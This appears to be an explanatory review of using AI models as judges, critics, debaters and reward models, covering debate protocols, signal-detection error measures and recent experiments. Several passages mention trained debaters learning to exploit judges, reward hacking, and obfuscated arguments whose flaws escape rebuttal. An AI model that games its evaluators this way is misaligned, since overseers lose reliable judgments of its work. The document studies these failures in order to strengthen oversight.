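# How AI critics, debaters and judges treat opposing arguments, and what shared training does to their errors

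## What do AI critics, debaters, judges and reward models do, and what counts as bias in them?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the checking of other models' output. A developer may have one model grade another's answers on a benchmark, search its code for mistakes, or supply the reward from which it learns. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the use of language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. This definition covers graders, critics, verifiers and reward models. An evaluator can be wrong because it is unfair, because it is not capable enough, or because the test was flawed, and much of the difficulty in studying evaluators is working out which cause is responsible.

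### Four roles and one bad proof

Suppose someone asks a model how many real numbers satisfy x² = 3x. The model divides both sides by x, gets x = 3, and answers that there is exactly one. The error is in the division, which is valid only when x is not zero. Zero is also a solution, so the correct answer is two.

A critic is a model that reads another model's answer and identifies any errors in it. Here it should point out the faulty division. A debater argues for an answer before a judge, a model or person who gives a verdict on one answer or decides between two. A reward model scores answers, and a training procedure then adjusts another model towards answers that score higher. Missing the faulty division causes a judge to get one benchmark item wrong, but it causes a reward model to reward the mistake every time it comes up in training.

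Verdicts come in several formats. Gu and colleagues list scores (from 1 to 10, say), yes/no answers, comparisons between two texts and multiple-choice selections.

### Why models evaluate models

The usual reason for using an AI judge is cost. Gu and colleagues describe expert assessment as expensive, hard to scale and not very consistent. Older automatic measures for translations and summaries, such as BLEU and ROUGE, rely heavily on counting words shared with a reference text and miss much of what makes an answer good.

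The other reason is that people cannot check some tasks, however much effort they put in. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate the easiest ones themselves. For harder tasks, they cannot do the work but can recognise when it is done well. For tasks that are harder still, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to find, so a second system has to point them out. The second system may be wrong about a flaw, so the first needs a chance to reply, and if this exchange goes on long enough it becomes a debate.

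Debate only helps if the truth has some advantage in it. Irving and colleagues described the advantage they needed as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. It plainly holds for the equation above, because whoever defends "exactly one" has to explain away x = 0, while the opponent needs only a single substitution that almost any judge can check. They hoped that if the claim holds more widely, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing theirs alone).

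Complexity theory gives some idea of which questions a weak judge could settle by hearing arguments. Let H be a judge whose time is limited to a polynomial in the length of the question q. A judge who answers alone computes H(q). A judge who checks one supplied argument x can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is true when some argument x survives every reply y. If the debaters play optimally over a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit.

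A debate about counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts is also false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until one number is left, which takes some 30 splits for a range of about a billion numbers. The judge can then settle the claim about the whole range with a little arithmetic and one primality check.

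Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, and their one experiment was modest. Two players saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images, compared with 59.4% accuracy from six random pixels. Requiring the liar to name its false digit at the start helped the honest player considerably. Without that requirement, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

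Irving and colleagues raised some of the doubts in the same paper. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may not be able to dislodge it. They called this belief bias, the tendency to evaluate arguments by prior belief instead of logical validity. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the 2018 framework assumed the honest debater could simulate exponentially many steps, and designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the original rule that a debater caught in a lie loses automatically, and left open whether obfuscated arguments, which contain flaws the honest side cannot locate, would become an obstacle on harder questions. Where such arguments exist, the lack of a rebuttal does not prove that an argument is sound.

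Experiments since then have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites experiments in which short debates failed to make judges more accurate, others in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and others in which trained debaters raised accuracy but also learned to exploit the judge. The 2018 claim is probably best treated as a hypothesis to test separately for each kind of judge and task.

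### Consultancy, assigned-side debate and proposer-critic debate

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared several protocols, mostly with judges weaker than the models they judged. The aim was to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate. One model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, say "one solution", and replies to the judge's probing questions, while no one argues for the other side. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks an answer. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. This represents a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The study also included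 an "open" version, in which the consultant defends the answer it would give anyway.

This choice greatly affects the scores. On questions with no hidden source text, the consultant model's own answer was right 84% of the time. A judge that always believed the consultant would therefore score 84% under open consultancy and 50% under assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues conceded that the assigned version is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat. The open version looks more like everyday use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise compares a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer to a consultancy judge.

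In assigned-side debate, the experimenters give two debaters opposite answers to defend, "one" for Alice and "two" for Bob, so one of them is always defending a false answer. By default they argue for three rounds. In the simultaneous version, each debater sees only the earlier rounds, while in the sequential version Bob also sees what Alice has just written. Both can reason in private, and the judge picks an answer after reading only their arguments. In the 2018 game, by contrast, the agents chose their own answers and could choose the same one, and the judge picked as winner the one it thought had told the most useful truth.

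Proposer-critic debate starts from one model's answer. A second model assesses or attacks it, the proposer may reply, and the judge rules. Versions differ in whether the critic may agree. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer defends the answer it prefers and its opponent has to argue the contrary, even when the proposer is right. In the cross-examination protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic is free to agree or disagree. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a protocol in which the proposer commits to claims about a computation step by step, and the cross-examiner either lets each step pass or stops the debate at a step it disputes. The judge then checks only that step. If the cross-examiner disputes nothing, the proposer wins. In the equation example, the judge would only have to decide whether one may divide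 by x.

A critic instructed to object will object to correct answers too, so its output isn't evidence that it tends to invent faults. Testing for that tendency requires a critic that is allowed to report no faults.

### Two kinds of error

False acceptance means passing a wrong answer as correct, as when a judge approves the division by x. False rejection means faulting a correct answer, such as the valid proof that rewrites the equation as x(x − 3) = 0 and reads off two solutions. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive" or "false alarm", which change meaning from paper to paper. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false alarm" for accepting a wrong answer, while *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for rejecting correct work.

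Both papers borrow from signal detection theory, which separates two properties of an evaluator. Discrimination, written d′, is how well it tells correct answers from wrong ones. Leniency is its general readiness to accept, and the criterion c measures it. Let FA be the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts and FR the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

d′ = −[z(FA) + z(FR)]

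c = ½[z(FR) − z(FA)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. This is the convention of Cai and colleagues in terms of the two error rates: a higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a readier yes. In Chen and colleagues' convention the sign of c runs the other way.

Take two judges, each with 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to rule on.

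| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 40 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Judge B | 70 | 16 | 77% | 1.52 | +0.24 |

For judge A, FR is 0.10 and FA is 0.40, with z-values of about −1.282 and −0.253. Their sum with the sign reversed gives d′, and half their difference gives c. For judge B the values are −0.524 and −0.994. The two judges discriminate equally well and err in opposite directions: A lets wrong answers through, B turns correct ones away. (The formulas assume that the evaluator's impressions of correct and of wrong answers form two normal curves of equal width, so the match is only as good as that assumption.)

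The judges have similar accuracy because half the answers in the test set are correct. If 900 of 1,000 answers were correct, A would be right on 87% and B on 71%. If 900 were wrong, A would be right on 63% and B on 83%.

Studies of AI judges also report two other summary figures, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Macro-F1 is the equally weighted average of two F1 scores (each the harmonic mean of precision and recall), one for the correct answers and one for the wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and truth, and it ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 at chance level. Judge A has a macro-F1 of 0.74 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.52, and judge B has 0.77 and 0.55, but neither measure shows which kind of mistake a judge makes more often. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), in which a judge marks each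 answer against a ten-point checklist, defines "leniency" differently, as the judge's total minus the true total, averaged over answers. This average can be zero even when the judge makes mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

When a model must choose between one right and one wrong answer, each mistake both accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so this kind of test cannot measure a general tendency to be lenient.

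Cai and colleagues had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. The explanations lowered the rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more correct answers. On average, c, which measures bias, dropped by about 0.4, while d′, which measures how well the judges tell correct answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change.

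Chen and colleagues found a shift the other way. Their five models checked restaurant recommendations that came with increasingly detailed accounts of how the assistant had supposedly verified them. When the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, false rejection rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The models still caught practically every planted error, and d′ did not decline. The judges had become more suspicious, not worse at telling good work from bad, a distinction that accuracy alone doesn't show. Two of the five models hardly changed. It is unclear why supporting text made one set of judges credulous and another wary. Chen and colleagues kept the decisive evidence visible and warned their models that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may partly explain the difference.

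### What can pass for bias

A judge that cannot do the algebra will approve a bad proof whoever wrote it. Its d′ is low, but it need not favour anyone. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after reading a debate than it did alone, and they thought it was probably too weak to reveal much about the protocols. One way to control for ability is to use questions that the judge can answer. Cai and colleagues used 70 easy items, on which their judges scored 93.2% when asked directly. Persuasive explanations still lowered the rate at which the judges rejected planted wrong answers from 84% to 77%, so lack of ability cannot fully account for the errors.

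Inconsistency may also explain some apparent bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests for bias by changing a text without affecting its correctness and checking whether the verdict changes. This is a sensible design, but some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. MiniMax M2.5, one of the models in Chen and colleagues' study, disagreed with itself across three runs of the same prompt in 16.8% of cases. A test that alters the text needs the model's rate of self-disagreement as its baseline.

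Real differences in quality are harder to rule out. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than the researchers expected from its capabilities, and speculated that the judges preferred models from their own family. That may be right, but the inference relies on an estimate of how well GPT-3.5 should debate, and GPT-3.5 may simply have argued badly.

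The order and length of the texts can also bias a judge. Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first or second. Kenton and colleagues found it stronger in debate than in their other protocols. They report that Khan and colleagues (2024) always put the correct answer first when showing each debate in a single order, so a judge that leaned towards the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was. One remedy is to show every debate in both orders, but Kenton and colleagues concluded that random placement is enough, at least for averages over many questions. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the tendency to favour the longer text even where it is less clear or less accurate. LLM judges tend to favour longer arguments, but this is hard to identify as bias because a sound rebuttal often needs more words than a bare assertion. Ye and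 colleagues address this by having another model lengthen an answer without changing whether it is right.

### Strictness, prior belief and kinship

A capable judge may still approve the bad proof for several reasons. It may approve nearly everything. It may have leaned towards the answer that the equation has one solution before it read the proof. Or it may come from the same model line as the proof's author, and either favour that author's work or overlook zero for the same reason the author did. A single verdict can't show which of these happened, and discussions of "judge bias" often treat them as the same thing.

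General strictness is measured by c across all answers, regardless of who wrote them or what they claim. A judge that rejects a third of the correct work from every source is harsh and possibly useless, but it doesn't favor any source.

To find out how an evaluator treats views it rejects, a researcher has to record its prior belief, meaning the answer it gives before seeing any argument, and then compare its error rates on arguments for and against that belief. The model's ability can again distort this comparison, because the questions it starts out wrong on are likely to be the hard ones. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the questions their open consultants got wrong were harder.

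Testing whether a judge favours related models requires comparing its verdicts on answers from different developers' models. Suppose the table's results for judges A and B came from one judge grading 200 answers from its own developer's models and 200 from a competitor's. The judge would tell right answers from wrong ones equally well in both sets, but would be more lenient towards its own developer's models (a difference of 0.75 in c). If the wrong answers in both sets were equally hard to spot, this leniency would be family preference. If c were instead the same and d′ were lower for its own developer's models, shared blind spots would be the more likely explanation, and telling the judge to be impartial would not fix them.

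This kind of similarity between models is hard to avoid in experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model and acknowledges that the two have similar architectures and training data distributions. It adds that developers may well end up using each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the same similarity would be present in real-world supervision.

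## Do critic models invent faults or overlook them, and does the judge check what they say?

The first studies of critic models had them criticise summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*) and model-written code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics also reported problems that did not exist, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but produce outputs that are harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics find flaws more easily as models improve.

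Someone reading a critique can catch an invented fault by testing the claim, but nothing in the critique points to a fault the critic overlooked. In the experiments that Elasky and colleagues ran themselves, with critics free to agree, overlooked faults were much more common than invented ones in most cases.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

The usual way to count a critic's errors is to check whether its verdict ("correct" or "incorrect") matches the truth. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked human evaluators to rate critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that scores them this way. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but the evaluators rated nearly a third of those (26.0% of the total) as low quality. Another 14.6% of the total had the wrong verdict but were rated as good.

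Their alternative was to have the model criticise a solution and write a corrected one, and then to grade the correction. Half of the supplied solutions were right, so a model that changed nothing would score 50%. Averaged over eight benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 55.1%, and o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, scored 65.6%. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. GPT-4o's scores varied widely by subject. It scored 84.6% on school maths problems but 30.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which means it ruined more correct solutions there than it repaired wrong ones.

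This looks like a critic inventing faults, though the design leaves room for doubt. When several models had solved a problem, Tang and colleagues chose a weaker model's solution, because such solutions often reach the right answer through vague or even mistaken steps. A critic that objects to a mistaken step is right to do so, even if the final answer is correct. The critic also had to write the new solution itself, so some of the lost accuracy may come from poor solving. But lack of subject knowledge can't explain all of it. Qwen2.5-72B-Math answered 86.3% of the questions in the science and engineering part of MMLU correctly when asked directly, but only 38.0% after criticising other models' solutions.

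Grading by final answer can also hide a critic's failure to check the reasoning. In a pilot on competition maths, Elasky and colleagues found a critic that accepted, without proof, the claim that a linear sequence was the extreme case of an inequality. The whole argument depended on this claim. The final number happened to be right, so grading against an answer key would have counted the approval as correct. They kept mathematics out of their main experiments for this reason.

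### What a critic is rewarded for

Training can push a critic towards either error. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics in a loop with a second model, the actor. The actor answers a maths problem, the critic gives a verdict and feedback, and the actor revises its answer. Only the critic learns. They first tried three rewards that depend on the revised answer:

- **Final correctness:** 1 if the revised answer is right, otherwise 0.
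- **Improvement:** the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original, so −1, 0 or 1.
- **Weighted correction:** 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

Critics trained with the rewards for final correctness and for improvement became too conservative. The actor changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but the critics barely improved at getting wrong answers fixed. Critics trained with the weighted reward became too aggressive. They got more wrong answers fixed but failed to keep the actor from changing correct ones.

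Some simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is right with probability p. If it objects, the actor fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s. If it approves, nothing changes. Under the final-correctness reward, approving earns p on average and objecting earns p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f, so objecting pays only when

(1 − p)f > ps.

A critic may rate an answer as probably wrong (p = 0.4) when its actor rarely manages a repair (f = 0.05, s = 0.2). The left side is then 0.03 and the right side 0.08, so approving the answer gives the critic the higher expected reward. The weighted reward multiplies the right side by 0.2, reducing it to 0.016, so objecting gives the higher reward instead. This can also happen when an answer is very likely right. With p = 0.8, f = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the left side is 0.06 and the weighted right side 0.032.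 If the weight were zero, so that the critic was rewarded only for faults found and repaired, objecting would give the higher reward whenever there was any chance of a repair.

The same reasoning explains why the improvement reward did no better than the final-correctness reward. The original answer is fixed before the critic starts writing, so subtracting its score lowers every critique's reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

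None of these rewards is given for an accurate verdict. Xi and colleagues found that each one made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other group. In signal detection terms, training had mostly changed how lenient the critic was. Their remedy has two stages. The first rewards the critic only when its verdict matches the answer key. The second adds the reward for final correctness, while keeping a smaller reward for the verdict and a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage model.

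This made the critic's verdicts more accurate. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter critic trained in two stages judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.3% for the better of two existing methods that rely on the revised answer. The actor's final accuracy improved less over that existing method, from 46.1% to 48.6%. Without any critic, it was 36.9%. Better verdicts probably matter more when the critic's output goes to a judge or sets a reward than when it only prompts a revision. The method requires an answer key during training, and a critic rewarded for convincing a judge can earn that reward in ways other than giving correct verdicts.

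Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models, of at most 14 billion parameters, as judges of other models' solutions. Every judge received the reference answer, so the task was more to compare answers than to solve problems. Some judges were then given a persona. A "lenient" persona, which asked for partial credit and forgiveness of errors, cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%. A "strict" persona cut Phi-4-mini's from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned before its verdict. Laddha and colleagues attribute Llama's drop to accepting wrong answers and Phi's to second-guessing right ones. The strongest judges hardly reacted. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point across six personas when it answered immediately.

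### Five pairings with a critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues used proposer-critic debate with a critic that was free to report no faults. The critic read the solution and committed to agreeing or disagreeing with it. The critic and proposer then exchanged two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The proposer and critic were the same model, and the judge came from the same developer.

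The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it exactly to a new one. The judge always saw the full problem and proposed answer. This is a harder setting for debate than one where the debaters can quote from a text the judge can't see.

The main comparison was open consultancy, and in another version the judge saw only the answer. The table shows wrong answers accepted, then correct answers rejected, each as a percentage of all answers. The last column is the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate.

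| Debaters and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 | +14.0 |
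| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 | −0.2 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairings. It made no detectable difference for the other two, where the data rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points. In the first three, wrongly accepted answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongly rejected answers changed little.

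These figures understate the effect because most of the proposed answers were right. About 26% of the Qwen3.5-122B solutions were wrong. The judge accepted roughly 61% of these wrong solutions under consultancy and 33% under debate, and rejected just under 5% of the correct ones in both conditions. By the measures used earlier, the judge was a good deal better at telling right from wrong under debate (d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.1) and a little stricter (c rose from about −0.97 to −0.62).

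How much the critic reduces false acceptances depends on the baseline. Both puzzle judges accepted more wrong answers after hearing only from the proposer than when working alone. Opus 4.5 wrongly accepted 16.0% of answers alone, 27.7% after hearing the proposer's defence, and 18.5% when a critic also took part. The critic therefore reversed much of the increase, but the judge still made slightly more of these errors than with no discussion. Debate also helped it accept more correct answers, about a third of which it had rejected when alone. Most of this gain came from the proposer's explanation, and it remained when the critic was added.

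Adding text from another model isn't enough by itself to help a judge. Elasky and colleagues tried a second independent consultant on the two Qwen pairings. It made no significant difference to the stronger judge and lowered the weaker one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

Further argument between the proposer and critic also made little difference. For the three pairings that improved, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions whether it read the whole debate or only the critic's opening position. The exception was Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, which changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance after reading the rebuttals and 28 the other way, though its overall error rate fell by only 0.2 points. Based on the reported error rates, rebuttals made this judge more inclined to accept answers (c drops from about −0.23 to −0.51) but no better at spotting mistakes (d′ stays at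 about 1.4). Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful for training the debaters.

### What the critics missed

The same method gives the critics' own error rates. The first two columns of the table below convert the reported shares of all answers into shares of the wrong answers and of the correct ones. The last two compare how often the critic was mistaken with how often the judge was mistaken when working alone.

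| Critic | Wrong answers it endorsed | Correct answers it faulted | Critic's error rate | Lone judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 1% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 51% | 3% | 21.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 5% | 10.7% | 21.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 4% | 20.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 16% | 23.7% | 25.1% |

All five critics were far more likely to overlook a fault than to invent one. Two endorsed about half of the wrong answers they were shown.

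The last two columns also show the first of the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose for debate to help: the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone. They state this condition in macro-F1, but plain error rates separate the critics in the same way. The three critics that helped were the three that were much more accurate than their judge. The gpt-oss critic was less accurate than a judge a sixth of its size working alone. Opus 4.6 missed half of the wrong answers but was still useful to a judge that did worse. How much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them is a more familiar measure, but it does not predict which critics helped, because every pairing had such a gap.

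Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus go through transcripts with a questionnaire, which gives some idea of how a critic comes to approve a wrong answer. In 85% to 100% of the wrong approvals it reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing. It checked the answer against the proposer's rule, or the proposer's way of breaking up the problem, instead of against the task. Reading the faulty solution of x² = 3x, such a critic would accept the division by x, confirm that the remaining algebra is right, and miss the error, which is in the division.

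Invented faults have a different origin and were more common on code. Critics made them on 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzles and on 3.0% to 10.7% of the programs. On code, the critic typically makes a slip while tracing the program by hand. In one example, the program reduced a counter at the end of each loop. The critic left that line out and wrongly reported that the program printed −1 instead of the expected 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues think that such a trace looks convincing to anyone who isn't running the program, whereas a false rule for a puzzle soon clashes with the worked examples. That is plausible, but no model served as critic on both tasks, so the difference could also come from the models.

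Critics did invent a few faults on puzzles. One Opus critic worked out the right rule and predicted the same row of cells as the proposer. It then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, called it an illegal colour, and stuck to this claim after the proposer quoted the row again.

### Does the judge check the critic?

Elasky and colleagues propose, as a second condition, that the judge must treat the critic's position as a claim to verify, not as testimony to summarise. Their best example is a problem that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic brought up the lower bound. The judge then tried three nodes and a total of 3, an input neither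 debater had run, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, dismissed a correct objection on a problem about blocking points on a grid. The critic had warned that the program fails when n = 0, where the right output is 1. The judge wrote in a table of test cases that the program prints 1 for n = 0 because of a special case in the code. The code has no such special case, and the program prints 4. The judge gave its own verdict a confidence of 0.99.

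In the reviewed transcripts, this judge did some of its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy and in 67% when it saw only the answer. With a critic, the figure fell to 31% in full debates and to 16% when the judge read only the critic's opening. Qwen3-4B's rate also fell, from 61–67% to 25–53%. The three judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 78% of their correct verdicts in every format, and usually in more than 90%.

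These rates come from a single AI reviewer, and no human had checked its labels. The reviewer belongs to the same model line as Opus 4.5, a judge it scored at 98% to 100%. Favouritism can't explain the whole pattern, since the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored nearly as high. The fall from 82% to 16% is also too large to be explained by sampling error.

These labels are harder to reconcile with the judges' verdicts. If a judge stops checking and relies on the critic, its errors should come to resemble the critic's. The gpt-oss critic wrongly endorsed 17.3% of all answers, but its judge wrongly accepted 13.0% when working alone and 13.5% in full debates, so it hardly moved towards the critic. The judges described as careful checkers ended up with error rates close to their critics', as they would if they had simply copied them. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 8.3% of answers, the same as its critic,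 and Qwen3.5-35B wrongly accepted 8.7%, compared with its critic's 7.2%.

Elasky and colleagues interpret the match as judges taking in a good signal, and that may be right. If the critic is usually correct, careful checking and blind copying lead to nearly the same verdicts. The gpt-oss judge may also have checked some critiques in hidden reasoning, which the saved transcripts may not include. Planting false critiques among the real ones would show whether a judge checks or copies, because a judge that checks should reject the false ones. Until that test is run, the claim that a judge must verify its critic has less support than the claim that the critic must be the better classifier.

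Judges can invent faults too. In one debate about a correct program, both debaters described accurately how it worked, but the judge decided that it would overwrite the last element of a list. The line just above the one the judge objected to prevents this. The reviewer found similar rationalising in 67% to 100% of the cases in which a judge rejected a correct answer, whereas wrong acceptances usually came from checking too little or from using the proposer's own framing. Telling a judge to work harder may therefore replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

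Critique did some harm in Laddha and colleagues' experiments, where three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised over up to five rounds. Every group ended up 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member had been alone. Laddha and colleagues suspect that a confident wrong verdict sometimes led a judge that had been right to change its verdict. No judge in these groups was clearly more able than the others, so the result fits the first condition that Elasky and colleagues propose.

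### How far the result can be trusted

Elasky and colleagues present their two conditions as a hypothesis. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the critic's lead over the judge from general capability. The two conditions also held or failed together in every pairing, so we can't tell from the data what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge that doesn't check, or a poor critic with a careful judge.

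The size of the gain depends on the setup. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, to trace an example itself, to demand a concrete failing input before marking a program wrong, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing these instructions cut the gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy without them. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model cut the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Debate scores barely changed in any of these versions. The critic was making up for the smaller judge's weaknesses, so it added less once the judge improved. But the shorter prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable form.

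Macro-F1 favours evaluators with balanced verdicts, but this accounts for little of debate's advantage here. On a test set where half the answers are correct, a judge guessing at random scores 0.50 if it says "correct" half the time and about 0.40 if it says so 90% of the time. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so the metric could make debate look better even if judges were no more accurate. For the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, however, random guessing at the judge's own rates of approval would score about 0.49 under consultancy and 0.50 under debate, which explains only one point of debate's fourteen-point advantage. Error rates are also lower under debate, falling from 19.5% to 12.1% for this pairing, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Opus.

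Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem when counting overlooked and invented faults. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the same team found that debate raised the judge's false-acceptance rate to 90%, from 30% when it saw the answer alone. They traced this to the benchmark. One task asks for a series of dates with both endpoints included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test passes only programs that return nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved, but the programs failed the test, so the approval counted as an error. An automated review later flagged at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. When the test is wrong, the results can't distinguish a critic that approves a good program from one that misses a bug.

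On the tasks with better answer keys, critics that could agree erred mostly by agreeing too often. This may be partly due to their instructions. Those for the programming tasks described a collaborative review in which the critic should agree if the solution was reasonable, and would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge then found correct. The critic could also lose by endorsing a wrong solution, but the wording leans towards approval. The critics were also reading answers written by copies of themselves, and a model may well be bad at spotting mistakes it would make itself.

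Elasky and colleagues varied the judge's prompt but not the critic's, so their results don't show how many of the overlooked faults a more sceptical critic prompt would have caught, or how many correct programs it would have wrongly faulted. The training results suggest that both numbers would be sizeable for small critics. The weakest critic, Qwen3.5-35B, was the exception to the general pattern and offers further support, because it faulted 16% of correct programs even under instructions that favoured agreement. Pressing a critic like that to find more faults would probably produce more false ones, unless training also rewards it for getting the verdict right.

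## Do judges weigh two opposing arguments fairly, or keep to what they already believed?

When debaters are assigned opposing sides, the judge always hears an objection, so disagreement alone doesn't indicate which answer is right, as it might if a critic were free to agree. The judge has to compare the two arguments, and it may already favor one answer.

### Judges with no view of their own

Debate has produced its best results with judges who could hardly have had a prior view about the answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote from the story, and a software tool marked quotations that matched the text as verified.

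People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time, respectively. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by having them write several drafts and keeping the one another model preferred. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

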